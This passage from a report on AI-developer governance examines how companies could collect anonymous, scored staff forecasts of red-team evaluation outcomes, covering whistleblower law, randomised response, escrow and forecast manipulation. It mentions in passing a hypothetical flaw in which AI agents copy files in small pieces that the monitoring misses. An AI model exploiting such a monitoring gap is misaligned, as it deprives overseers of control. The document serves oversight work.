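In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. The only signer then at Google DeepMind gave his name. We can't tell from 13 volunteers how common fear of retaliation was, but these six thought it unsafe to put their names to a fairly general statement, which was less specific than a forecast about a named safeguard would be.

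The signers asked companies not to punish risk-related criticism, by withholding equity or otherwise, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Employees also have to be able to check that a staff survey is anonymous without relying on the company's word.

In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Her coworkers can't rule it out either, so the case may make them more cautious whichever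 account is true.

Developers have published more about their internal reporting rules since 2024. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. The company has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, while the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions. Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, could not tell what legal basis Anthropic had for calling these reports protected.

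The legal basis matters because, according to AIWI, a company's policy usually gives staff no rights that a court would enforce unless it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't cancel them. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and others finding that people who reported wrongdoing inside their company account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Staff who keep a concern inside the company can therefore still face retaliation, but the figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most employees probably complain internally first.

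### Would the law protect a forecast?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law that protects whistleblowers at AI developers specifically. Suppose Maria, the invented engineer from earlier, answers 75% on a survey form and gives no reasons. Her answer would probably not count as a protected disclosure, for several reasons:

- Maria has to be a "covered employee", responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An analysis by a legal research group, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, concludes that this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, though courts may have to decide. It doesn't include contractors, whom developers often hire as red-teamers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.
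- She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A flaw that lets AI agents copy files might never reach it.
- She has to tell the right person. The text on FindLaw lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over her, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside survey organisation is not on the list.

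A forecast given only as a number also contains very little information. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect people who warn only of the risk of a critical safety incident. But the law doesn't mention forecasts, so a court could interpret it more broadly.

Maria would have a better case if she described the flaw and sent her reasons to a manager, but then she would no longer be anonymous. She could also use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires of developers with revenue above $500 million. The developer has to update her monthly and report such disclosures to its directors every quarter. Because the channel requires only good faith, an engineer with an honest hunch could use it properly. If the company then identified and punished her, she could still have no retaliation claim under this section, because she would need reasonable cause to sue.

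A forecast that an auditor will find a broken rule may be closer to a protected disclosure than a forecast that the auditor will find weak safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the right person. If Jonas forecasts that an auditor will find a breach of the framework, and explains that the breach has already happened, the law may protect his explanation even if it doesn't protect the number he gives.

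In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This rule favours employees, but anonymity makes it harder to use, because managers who didn't know who gave a forecast can't have punished anyone for it. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

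No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the subject in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect them had been in a Senate committee since May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's.

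The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's bill in the U.S. Senate, would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. It would protect reports, including internal ones, that a company failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An engineer who forecasts that a red team will copy the model's weights, and describes the security flaw it will use, would therefore have a fairly strong claim to protection. It is still doubtful that a forecast of 75% with no explanation would be protected. Employees who won their case would get their job back and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

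The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur", which fits a forecast better than California's wording does. But the forecast has to concern a breach of EU law, and a safeguard can fail without any law being broken.

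A developer should therefore tell staff plainly that the law may not protect their forecasts. It could promise in employment contracts to treat forecasts as protected, and it could put a link to the legally protected channel on the survey form.

### Answers that nobody can pin on a person

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects respondents without depending on the law. In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you think the red team has a better than even chance of getting past the safeguard?" People whose coin lands heads answer truthfully, and the others say yes whatever they think.

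Nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes was sincere, but the organiser can still estimate how many people believe it. Half of the group says yes because of the coin, so

share saying yes = ½ + ½ × true share

true share = 2 × share saying yes − 1.

If 60% say yes, the estimate is 20%. With 40 people, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

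2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.15, or about 15 percentage points.

The true share could then plausibly be from zero to about 50%. Asking the same 40 people directly would give a standard error of about 6 points if everyone answered honestly. To reduce the standard error to 5 points, the organiser would need about 64 honest answers to a direct question but 384 with the coin. Few AI developers have 384 people who know much about one safeguard.

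The larger problem is that frightened people may say no when the coin toss requires them to say yes. Suppose the true share is 20%, but a quarter of the people required to say yes say no instead. Only 47.5% of the group then says yes, and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −5%. Each person who disobeys also makes the remaining yes answers look more sincere, which gives others a reason to disobey. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, argue that the protection breaks down in this way when a company uses the method repeatedly.

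### An experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested a version that takes the coin out of the respondent's hands. They call it hard garbling. The survey system always records a yes as a yes, and it changes a preset 20% of no answers to yes. If r is the share of recorded yes answers, the estimate of the true share is

(r − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2).

The researchers worked with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. An outside research institute phoned 2,245 workers from two plants outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or garbled ones. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted to build rapport, and whether the survey recorded the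 worker's team and supervisor.

| Reported behaviour | Direct question, no extra protection | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The last two relative increases are so large partly because hardly anyone admitted to these experiences when asked directly, but all three effects are too consistent to be chance. Neither building rapport nor removing team names had a clear effect on its own, although there was some evidence that the protections worked better together.

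The researchers checked whether workers had misunderstood the method. About 9% got at least one comprehension question wrong. When the researchers counted these workers' answers as no, garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. They also asked everyone another sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say yes, so they had apparently responded to the protection garbling gave their specific answers rather than to a general feeling of trust.

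Nobody checked the harassment reports against what had happened. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers don't invent harassment, which is plausible where reporting it carries a stigma. Engineers have less reason to avoid exaggerating a forecast, and some may want to delay a release or embarrass a rival team. They are also forecasting something uncertain rather than recalling an experience. The experiment is good evidence that deniability makes frightened employees more willing to speak, but it can't show that their forecasts would be accurate.

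### How much accuracy does deniability cost?

The computer can reduce the noise by fixing in advance how many answers it changes. The factory survey aimed to preset two out of every ten answers to yes, whatever the workers said. The following table applies each method to 40 engineers, assuming that 20% truly mean yes and that everyone follows the instructions.

| Method | Standard error | Chance that a recorded yes was sincere |
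|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6.3 points | 100% |
| Coin toss | 15.5 points | 33% |
| Computer changes each no with a 20% chance | 9.5 points | 56% |
| Computer presets exactly 8 answers to yes | 7.1 points | 56% |

Presetting eight answers is almost as accurate as asking directly, but it gives less protection if the answers leak. Anyone who sees 20 recorded yes answers and knows that the computer supplied eight can work out that at least 12 people meant yes.

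Garbling also works only with yes-or-no questions, so the organiser learns how many people put the chance above 50% but not whether they would say 55% or 95%. Asking about several thresholds helps, but every extra question reduces the protection. If an employee answers no to five questions and the computer changes each no to yes with a 20% chance, the record will show five yes answers only about once in 3,000 times. Managers who saw five yes answers could therefore be fairly sure that at least one was sincere. The organiser should avoid linking one person's answers across questions for this reason, but scoring requires linking them.

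### Minimum group sizes and outside custody

Most companies that run staff surveys hide results for small groups, and a developer might do the same for any group of fewer than ten people. This protection can fail when groups overlap. Suppose the average forecast is 40% among all 12 safety engineers and 36.8% among the 11 who have worked there for over a year. A manager can multiply each average by its group size and subtract to find that the newest engineer answered about 75%. The organiser should fix the groups in advance and never publish results for two groups that differ by only a few people.

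A minimum group size of ten would also hide the four people who know about the slow copying. The organiser could group them with engineers who review the code or maintain related systems. The group's forecast would be less informative if those colleagues know less, but a group of four would give almost no protection.

Written comments are even more likely to reveal who wrote them, because the details may point to the writer. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify many people who use the internal channel that SB 53 requires, particularly if only a small pool of employees has access, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try. An outside organisation could collect the comments instead. If an employee mentioned slow copying, for example, the organisation could tell the red team to test it along with five other methods. Managers would then learn about the flaw from the test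 and might never know that an employee had mentioned it.

The outside organisation could be a university, a law firm or the evaluator itself. It would collect the answers on its own system, give the company only group results, and delete the individual answers on a set date. In Bangladesh, too, senior managers were to receive only group results.

Outside custody still depends on people doing what they promised. One interviewer in Bangladesh understood the procedure for entering garbled answers but didn't follow it, so the researchers had to discard that person's 101 interviews. Employees may also doubt the independence of an organisation that the developer pays. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a private coin toss, despite its faults, may be better where staff have little trust in the organisation running the survey, because respondents control the toss themselves.

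### Should a warning wait for a second person?

A reporting escrow holds a complaint until someone else makes a matching one. The lawyers Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed this in 2012 so that nobody would have to come forward alone. At an AI developer, the escrow holder might tell managers about a suspected flaw only after two engineers had reported it.

An escrow works poorly if few people know about the problem. Suppose each person who knows about a flaw has an independent 30% chance of depositing a warning:

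| People who know about the flaw | Chance of at least one warning | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 4 | 76% | 35% |
| 10 | 97% | 85% |

If four people are each 30% likely to give a warning, waiting for a second warning cuts the chance that managers hear anything from 76% to 35%. The escrow can make up for this if it makes people more willing to give a warning. If it doubled each person's likelihood to 60%, the chance of at least two warnings would rise to 82%.

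In the Bangladeshi factories, when the surveyed members of a team included at least one who reported being sexually harassed, they included a second only 8% of the time. For threats, the figure was 17%. An escrow that waits for more than one report would have withheld most of these. Teammates are probably more likely to know about a software flaw than about harassment, so an escrow may work better at an AI developer. But for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the holder should pass on a single credible warning.

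### How to score people without naming them

Maria can't have a track record unless somebody knows that the 75% in March and the 40% in June came from the same person. Rewards also make anonymity harder to keep, because if the company pays a bonus to everyone who predicted that the safeguards would fail, their colleagues will soon find out who they were.

A third party could hold the key that links names to forecasts:

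1. An outside organisation gives each employee a code number and keeps the list of names.
2. Employees submit forecasts under their codes to a different organisation, which never sees the names.
3. After each evaluation, that organisation scores the forecasts and updates the record for each code.
4. In the next round, it gives the company one combined forecast, in which codes with better records count for more.
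5. Once a year, the keeper of the names pays rewards for all the questions together, including harmless ones about test scores or release dates.

Paying for many questions at once makes it hard to work out anyone's answer to a particular one. Managers still benefit from the track records, though they can't directly ask the best forecaster what she has seen. The holder could pass their questions to her through the system, and she could decide whether to answer.

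The key has to exist for as long as it takes to build a useful record, and during that time a court could order the keeper to hand over the names. But the record could also help an employee. If the company fired Maria, she could ask the keeper to confirm what she had forecast and when, though she would still need evidence that her managers knew about the forecast.

Garbling doesn't combine well with this system. In Bangladesh even the researchers could not tell which recorded answers were sincere, so they could not have scored anyone. The outside organisation could store the ungarbled answers for scoring and garble only what it gives the company, but then employees could not plausibly deny their answers to the organisation or to anyone who broke into its files.

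A compromise is to score people only on questions that carry little risk. Employees could forecast ordinary test results under their own codes. When they answered a sensitive question, the system would discard the code and attach only a broad label to the answer, such as "top third for accuracy". In a company with 200 forecasters, about 67 people would share that label. But someone good at predicting test scores may be no better than average at predicting whether a safeguard will fail.

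If staff are not very afraid of retaliation, named or coded forecasts with scores will be more informative. If they are afraid, a yes-or-no question with randomly garbled answers may reveal more, even though it gives no one a track record.

### Silence and mild forecasts

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 safety staff answer a survey, and 12 of them expect the safeguards to fail. The report to managers might put the share of worried staff at 20%. But the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 40 are worried, to 52%, if all of them are. Fear of retaliation makes the higher figures more plausible, because staff who expect failure have the most reason not to answer.

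Even if all staff answered, that wouldn't show that they had said what they expect. Suppose 12 of 20 engineers privately think a safeguard has a 70% chance of failing, and the other eight think the chance is 15%. If the 12 are frightened and write 15% because they think it is the safe answer, all 20 forecasts will be 15%. The forecasts would look the same if every engineer trusted the safeguard, or if a manager had told them all what to write.

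A developer can test for fear by copying the design of the Bangladeshi experiment. It would ask a random half of its staff directly whether failure is more likely than not, and ask the other half with garbling. Suppose 15% of 100 people say yes to the direct question, and the estimate from 100 garbled answers is 35%. If the computer changes each no to a yes with a 20% chance, the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 7 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The developer would know, before any evaluator had reported, that many staff were holding back. If the two figures are close, either staff feel safe or they don't trust the garbling, and a comprehension check can't fully show which.

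Participation rates are a cruder sign. In the Bangladeshi survey, teams' response rates were mostly unrelated to how much harassment their members reported, though teams with more threats responded slightly less. Most of the workers who didn't take part had never been reached by phone, and 96% of those reached agreed to participate. Staff who don't respond to an employer's email are more likely to have chosen not to.

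Suppose a team of ten usually has an 80% response rate in surveys on harmless subjects, but only five people answer the safety forecast. If people decide independently, a rate this low would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A developer with thirty such teams should therefore expect about one false alarm per round. If the same team's response rate drops repeatedly, and only on safety questions, the outside organisation should offer the team's members confidential interviews.

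Managers should not see who answered or set targets for participation. Unreturned forms are the developer's one sign that staff are afraid, and it would lose that sign if employees under pressure to respond simply wrote 10% in every box. It is better to put "I prefer not to answer" on every form and have the outside organisation count how often each large group chooses it.

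## Could staff, managers or evaluators manipulate the result?

Besides acting out of fear, staff may give false forecasts to influence decisions. An engineer with shares in the company may write 10% to keep managers calm so that a release goes ahead on time. Someone who thinks the company is moving too fast may write 90% to delay it. Forecasting falsely to influence whoever reads the forecast is called price manipulation, a term from prediction markets that applies equally well to surveys.

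In outcome manipulation, a forecaster changes the event to make their forecast come true, even though the forecast may have been sincere. For example, an engineer who expects a red team to succeed could tell one of the testers where to look.

### Betting on an event and then helping it along

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled a company whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. The employees start with different opinions and see different evidence. Each can also put in costly effort to help the project or to hinder it. The chance of success then follows

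log-odds of success = initial log-odds + evidence + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each m is one employee's effort, positive if it helps the project and negative if it hinders it.

In the model, everyone who has bet on success helps, and everyone who has bet on failure hinders. Their efforts partly offset each other, which wastes some work, but they don't generally cancel out. The same effort changes a probability more when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. For instance, an effort of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62% but a 10% chance only to about 15%. The employee whose own estimate is closer to 50% therefore gets more from the same effort and works harder. With two equally cautious traders, the combined effort moves the event's probability somewhat closer to 50%, but never enough to push the price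 past 50%.

Serious safety findings are usually unlikely, so the model suggests that betting on them would make them slightly more common. But it assumes that influencing the outcome is equally easy for everyone, and at an AI developer managers can influence an evaluation much more easily than engineers can. Ottaviani and Sørensen also left it to later research to measure how much manipulation happens in real companies.

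### Who gains from a finding?

The Brier score creates the same temptation without a market. For someone who gave a finding the probability q, its occurrence improves (that is, lowers) the score by

q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1.

An engineer who said 70% scores 0.4 better if the testers get through the safeguard than if they fail. Managers whose official estimate was 10% score 0.8 better if the testers fail, so they have twice as much at stake. They also negotiate the test's scope and control the testers' access. If the company scores official estimates and takes the scores seriously, the overall pressure is probably towards fewer findings. Some of that pressure is welcome, because the honest way to make a finding less likely is to repair the safeguard.

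An engineer who has forecast a finding could leave the flaw unfixed. The repair records would show this only as a delay, and engineers have many good reasons for delays. A pattern would be more suspicious, for example if an engineer usually fixes flaws in ten days but takes thirty when a forecast is open.

A tip to a tester should show up in the red team's log. If the testers ignored the obvious targets and went straight to one obscure component, the organiser should ask why. They may have been tipped off, or they may just have been experienced. A second team with no staff contact can help the organiser tell which. If it needs thirty hours to find what the first team found in one, a tip becomes more likely.

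Managers are better placed to steer testers away from problems. They could narrow the scope, delay access to a tool or supply an out-of-date description of the system. The organiser should keep dated copies of the scope and ask evaluators to record every request that the company refused or answered late. If the scope shrinks after the forecasts come in, and the parts removed are exactly those that staff were worried about, that would strongly suggest manipulation.

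*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) shows that scoring rules can reward honest forecasts without rewarding sabotage, but they cost the organiser far more. Suppose a company pays each forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). The engineer who said 70% gets $910 if the testers succeed and $510 if they fail, so sabotage that helps them succeed is worth $400. If the company also pays everyone $1,000 whenever the testers fail, the engineer gets $1,510 in that case and has no reason to help them. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still has the highest expected payout. But with 200 forecasters, the bonus costs $200,000 each time the testers fail.

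This solution creates a further problem in a safety exercise. The bonus gives all 200 people a reason to want a clean report, and they can get one just as well by hiding a flaw as by fixing it. It is hard to say which outcome a scoring rule should favour at a company that wants to hear about its flaws.

### Agreements and hints

A team could agree to give mild forecasts, which would then be unusually close together. If about 30% of a team's answers to ordinary questions fall between 5% and 15%, and eight members answer independently, all eight will land in that range about once in 15,000 times. Members may have a good reason for giving similar answers, such as having all watched the safeguard pass a hard test. They may also share the optimism that Cowgill and Zitzewitz found among project members at Google, or the same fear of retaliation. The organiser can compare their answers with those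 of engineers outside the team who know the system.

An agreement among staff to report low forecasts is fragile if the forecasts are private. A member who believes the probability is 70% but writes 10% has a lower expected score than if they had answered truthfully, and they can break the agreement without colleagues knowing. The survey form should therefore not produce a receipt that colleagues could demand to see. Schemes that reward people for agreeing with one another would remove this protection, because a team whose members all wrote 10% would earn the full reward whatever the evaluators found.

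A manager can influence a team without an explicit agreement, for example by remarking that it would be a surprise if anyone got in. To detect this, the organiser can collect forecasts twice, once when the questions come out and once just before the evaluation. Suppose the median in one manager's team falls from 45% to 20%, while in other teams it falls from 44% to 41%. That leaves about 22 points of the team's drop to explain. The cause might be a repair, in which case there should be a record of it.

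Managers can also close the forecast gap by raising the official estimate. If they expect staff to say 45%, they can write 40% and avoid an alarm. But they then have to explain why they did nothing about a safeguard they thought had a 40% chance of failing.

A developer that wants its staff to look well informed could train them to predict the test by giving them the evaluator's earlier reports and having them practise on similar attacks. Some of this is useful, since an engineer who practises attacking a safeguard will learn where it is weak. But staff might learn the evaluator's habits and stop looking for other weaknesses. Their scores would then be good on familiar tests and much worse when the evaluator tried something new, so each evaluation should include a few questions about methods the evaluator hasn't used before.

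Leaked forecasts might also influence what evaluators test. A red team that hears most engineers expect the content filter to fail may spend its first two days on the filter, and it may barely test the monitoring if it hears that everyone trusts it. In both cases the forecasts would look more accurate than they were. In the red team's log, the time spent on each safeguard would match the forecasts, whereas a second team that hadn't seen them would probably divide its time differently.

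Telling testers where engineers expect trouble is a good idea for safety, but it could skew the forecast scores. The organiser can avoid this by splitting the evaluation. In the first 40 hours, the testers work without seeing the forecasts, and only findings from those hours count towards the scores. The testers then read the forecasts and get another 20 hours to follow them up.

### Do other people correct a false forecast?

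Hanson, the economist who blames office politics for the failure of company markets, thinks manipulators can make a prediction market more accurate. If a manipulator pushes the price of a contract worth 45 cents down to 20 cents, better-informed traders can expect to gain 25 cents on each one they buy. The more money manipulators are willing to lose, the more others can gain by becoming informed and trading against them.

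*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a formal model in which the other traders know that someone may be manipulating the market but are unsure which price the manipulator wants. They adjust for the manipulation they expect, so on average it has no effect. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can improve accuracy by making it more profitable to be informed. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson applies the argument to markets that use real money and let almost anyone take part.

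A staff forecast lacks two of a prediction market's protections against manipulation. If only four people know that the monitoring misses files copied in small pieces, higher profits won't attract another informed participant. And in a private survey, nobody can trade against a false answer. If six of 40 engineers write 10% when they believe 70%, the average falls by nine points and no trading corrects it, though the median is harder to move.

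Even in open markets, traders can be slow to correct a manipulated price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet play money that they could convert into donations to charity. The researchers randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points in some markets, down by five in others and left the rest alone. Their bets contained no information, so well-informed traders should have undone them. The initial 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

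Pushing a price cost no more than about $2. The markets had an average of 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets, a number within the range of the small internal markets at Siemens and Hewlett-Packard. In markets with more traders than usual, traders undid 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in the others. In a follow-up on 110 markets that used money convertible into dollars, the researchers pushed prices by four points. The effect seemed to fade faster but was still visible after six days.

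A five-point push would rarely matter to a manager unless the forecast gap was close to the alarm threshold. If the true gap is 33 points and the alarm sounds at 30, a five-point push prevents the alarm. Based on the main experiment, about 3.5 points of that push would remain a month later, just enough to keep the alarm from sounding. Larger pushes might fade faster, because other traders would be more likely to find the price implausible.

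Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders partly learn from the price itself, so a false price changes what they believe. When the forecasting site Metaculus had an estimate for the same question, 47% of the push faded within a week, compared with 23% when it didn't, though this difference could be due to chance. At an AI developer, the comparison group's forecasts could give managers a similar second estimate. Staff could also learn from a false running average, which is a reason not to show them one while they are still answering.

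### What suspicion does to managers

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) tested how managers use a market that someone may be manipulating. In each session, eight students traded and four acted as managers. One of three possible situations was true. Half of the traders could rule out one false situation, and the other half could rule out the other, so their combined information identified the true one. After watching the prices, the managers voted for one of three policies or a safe option. Each manager gained 400 points from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one, and gained 100 from the safe option.

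In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the others, the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that they were present.

| | Highest price pointed to the truth | Managers chose the right policy |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 92.9% | 92.9% |
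| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 58.9% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 42.9% |

In the second row, the prices were as good as in the first, but the managers used them much less and earned only 63% of what they would have earned by always following the market. Votes for the safe option rose from 2.4% to 13.1%, which is statistically significant at the usual level. The drop in correct decisions is just short of significant.

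Actual manipulation did more damage than the suspicion of it. When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market and always chosen the safe option, partly because they often voted against the prices. Following the prices would still have been profitable on average. The highest price was right in 25 of the 28 markets where it was at least four times the second highest.

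In the experiment, the manipulators were better at hiding the truth than at making people believe something false, and confused managers could fall back on a safe option. But at an AI developer, the default is usually to release the model on schedule, so someone who wants the release to go ahead may only have to make the forecasts look unreliable.

The results also show why Hanson's argument may fail inside a company. The number of traders and the information they had were fixed, so the manipulators' losses couldn't attract anyone better informed. In another laboratory experiment, by Hanson and two colleagues, half of the traders earned more if the price was high, and the rest corrected for their bias. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulation could make a market fail. Choo and colleagues report that prices in that experiment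 became completely uninformative, and that inexperienced observers who relied on them did worse than they would have by guessing.

Part of the difference may be how much people know about one another's motives. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, analyses a market with two participants, in which the first gains from a high final price. If the second is certain of this motive, the first can often prove sincerity by making a trade that would be too expensive for a liar, and no information is lost. This no longer works if the second is unsure whether the motive exists and the motive is large enough. A developer should therefore tell managers which groups of staff have a bonus or a large shareholding that depends on the release. A general warning that some answers may be false would leave managers suspicious without telling them which answers to doubt.

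Managers and staff also need to understand the method. *Improving decisions with market information* (Dianat and Siemroth, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers traded on the state of a project and a manager used the prices to make a decision. It compared two market designs. Managers made worse decisions with the design that should have been better in theory until the researchers told participants how the market was supposed to work. Decisions then improved, and the two designs did about equally well. Explaining the method briefly may therefore help more than refining the scoring rule.

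### The warning that makes itself wrong

Suppose an engineer forecasts a 70% chance that the red team will get past a safeguard. The managers repair the safeguard, and the red team finds nothing. The engineer's Brier score is 0.49, but a false forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. The engineer may have prevented a serious failure but is recorded as having made a bad forecast.

If the managers would not have acted without this engineer's warning, lying would usually have been a mistake, because the flaw would have remained. The false 10% forecast helps the engineer only if somebody else warns the managers, and when there are many forecasters, each can hope that another will.

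Suppose 40 engineers all think the red team has a 70% chance of getting through if nobody touches the safeguard. The managers have said they will investigate if the median forecast is 40% or more, and staff expect them to repair the flaw in 80% of such cases. If the repair always works, the red team's chance after an investigation is 0.2 × 70% = 14%. An engineer who expects the others' forecasts to trigger an investigation can expect a score of 0.12 by answering 14% and 0.43 by answering 70%, where lower is better. If all 40 reason this way, the median is 14% and the managers do nothing, so the red team still has a 70% chance of getting through.

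All of these engineers answered honestly. They were asked whether the red team would make a finding, and they took into account that a repair could prevent one.

The effect also distorts the company's record of past warnings. Suppose staff give a 70% chance to each of ten findings. Managers repair five of the flaws, and evaluators find none of those but four of the other five. Because only four of the ten findings occur, staff seem to have exaggerated, and managers may discount their next warning. Among the unrepaired flaws, though, the rate is 80%. That figure may also mislead, because managers probably repaired the flaws for which they had the best evidence.

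### Scoring the version that staff were worried about

The best remedy is to keep a copy of the system as it was when staff made their forecasts and have the red team attack both that copy and the repaired version. Staff are then forecasting whether the testers can get past the old safeguard, so a repair no longer affects anyone's score. Engineers who forecast a finding also no longer gain by leaving the flaw in place.

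This takes more of the testers' time, although they can focus on the parts the company changed. They may need to simulate the company to run an old monitoring system. The method doesn't work for findings about governance, because nobody can rerun a board meeting under the old rules.

Cancelling the question after a repair is cheaper, but it removes most of the expected penalty for a false alarm. Suppose an engineer who wants to delay a release believes the chance of a finding is 30% but writes 95%. Normally this would worsen the engineer's expected score by (0.95 − 0.30)², or about 0.42. If a high forecast leads to a repair and a cancelled question 80% of the time, the expected penalty falls to about 0.08.

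The same problem occurs in markets that help a manager choose among several options, because bets on the rejected options are void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes online experiments in which people exploited this only when a trader was alone and could move the price far enough, and the decision followed the price automatically or nearly so. A developer should therefore not promise to delay a release whenever the forecasts pass a certain number, especially when only one or two people are forecasting.

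The organiser can also restore the penalty by picking one in five of the cancelled questions at random, having the red team test the old version, and counting those scores five times. The expected penalty for the false 95% forecast then returns to 0.42, and nobody has to leave a real flaw unrepaired to score a forecast.

### Rewards for confirmed warnings

A company that demonstrates a flaw before repairing it can count the warning as correct. The engineer who said 70% would then score 0.09 instead of 0.49. Neither the engineer who forecast the flaw nor the manager it would embarrass should confirm it. A warning that nobody can confirm should still be scored as usual, because otherwise staff could raise false alarms without hurting their scores.

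A cash reward for confirmed warnings gives staff a new reason to manipulate outcomes. An engineer could plant a flaw, or keep quiet about one until the next round of rewards. The version history shows who introduced a flaw and when, but not whether they did it on purpose. Paying the same amount for reported flaws year-round would remove the reason to wait.

### Small stakes

Small rewards give staff little reason to commit sabotage, but they also do little to discourage lying. If the best possible score earns $50, the engineer who said 70% earns only $20 more if there is a finding than if there isn't. Someone who believes 70% but writes 10% worsens their expected score by 0.36, which costs them $18. An employee whose shares would gain thousands of dollars from an on-time release will hardly notice that loss.

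Larger rewards wouldn't solve this. The maximum reward would have to be about $14,000 per person for each question to outweigh $5,000 in share gains, and the engineer would then gain over $5,000 from a finding. A developer is better off with small rewards or none, as at Koch, where nearly everyone took part for recognition alone. The developer then has to deal with false forecasts in other ways, such as private answers and disclosure of who gains from the release. A ban on betting elsewhere also matters, since a public market could bring back the large stakes the developer had avoided.

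### Sealed forecasts

If an outside organisation seals the forecasts until the evaluators have reported, the forecasts can't influence the evaluators or prompt the developer to fix a problem before they report. The forecasts can then be scored fairly, but they give no early warning.

The outside organiser can divide the questions by severity. It could seal the forecasts about minor weaknesses, where a few weeks' delay does little harm, and use them to measure how accurate staff are. Managers would see the forecasts about serious dangers immediately, but the testers still wouldn't. If comments on a supposedly minor question describe a severe flaw, the organiser should unseal that question, even though it can then no longer be used as a clean test of the company's accuracy.

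## How could a developer run this, and would simpler methods do as well?

No AI developer has published a procedure for the whole exercise, so the one below is pieced together from the evidence so far. Its thresholds are judgement calls that a first trial would probably change.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Three weeks before the external evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator agree on a one-page scope statement and store a copy of the version under test. Their contract lets the evaluator tell an outside custodian, such as a university, how each question came out. It also lets the developer tell the chosen employees about the test, which evaluators' confidentiality rules might otherwise forbid.
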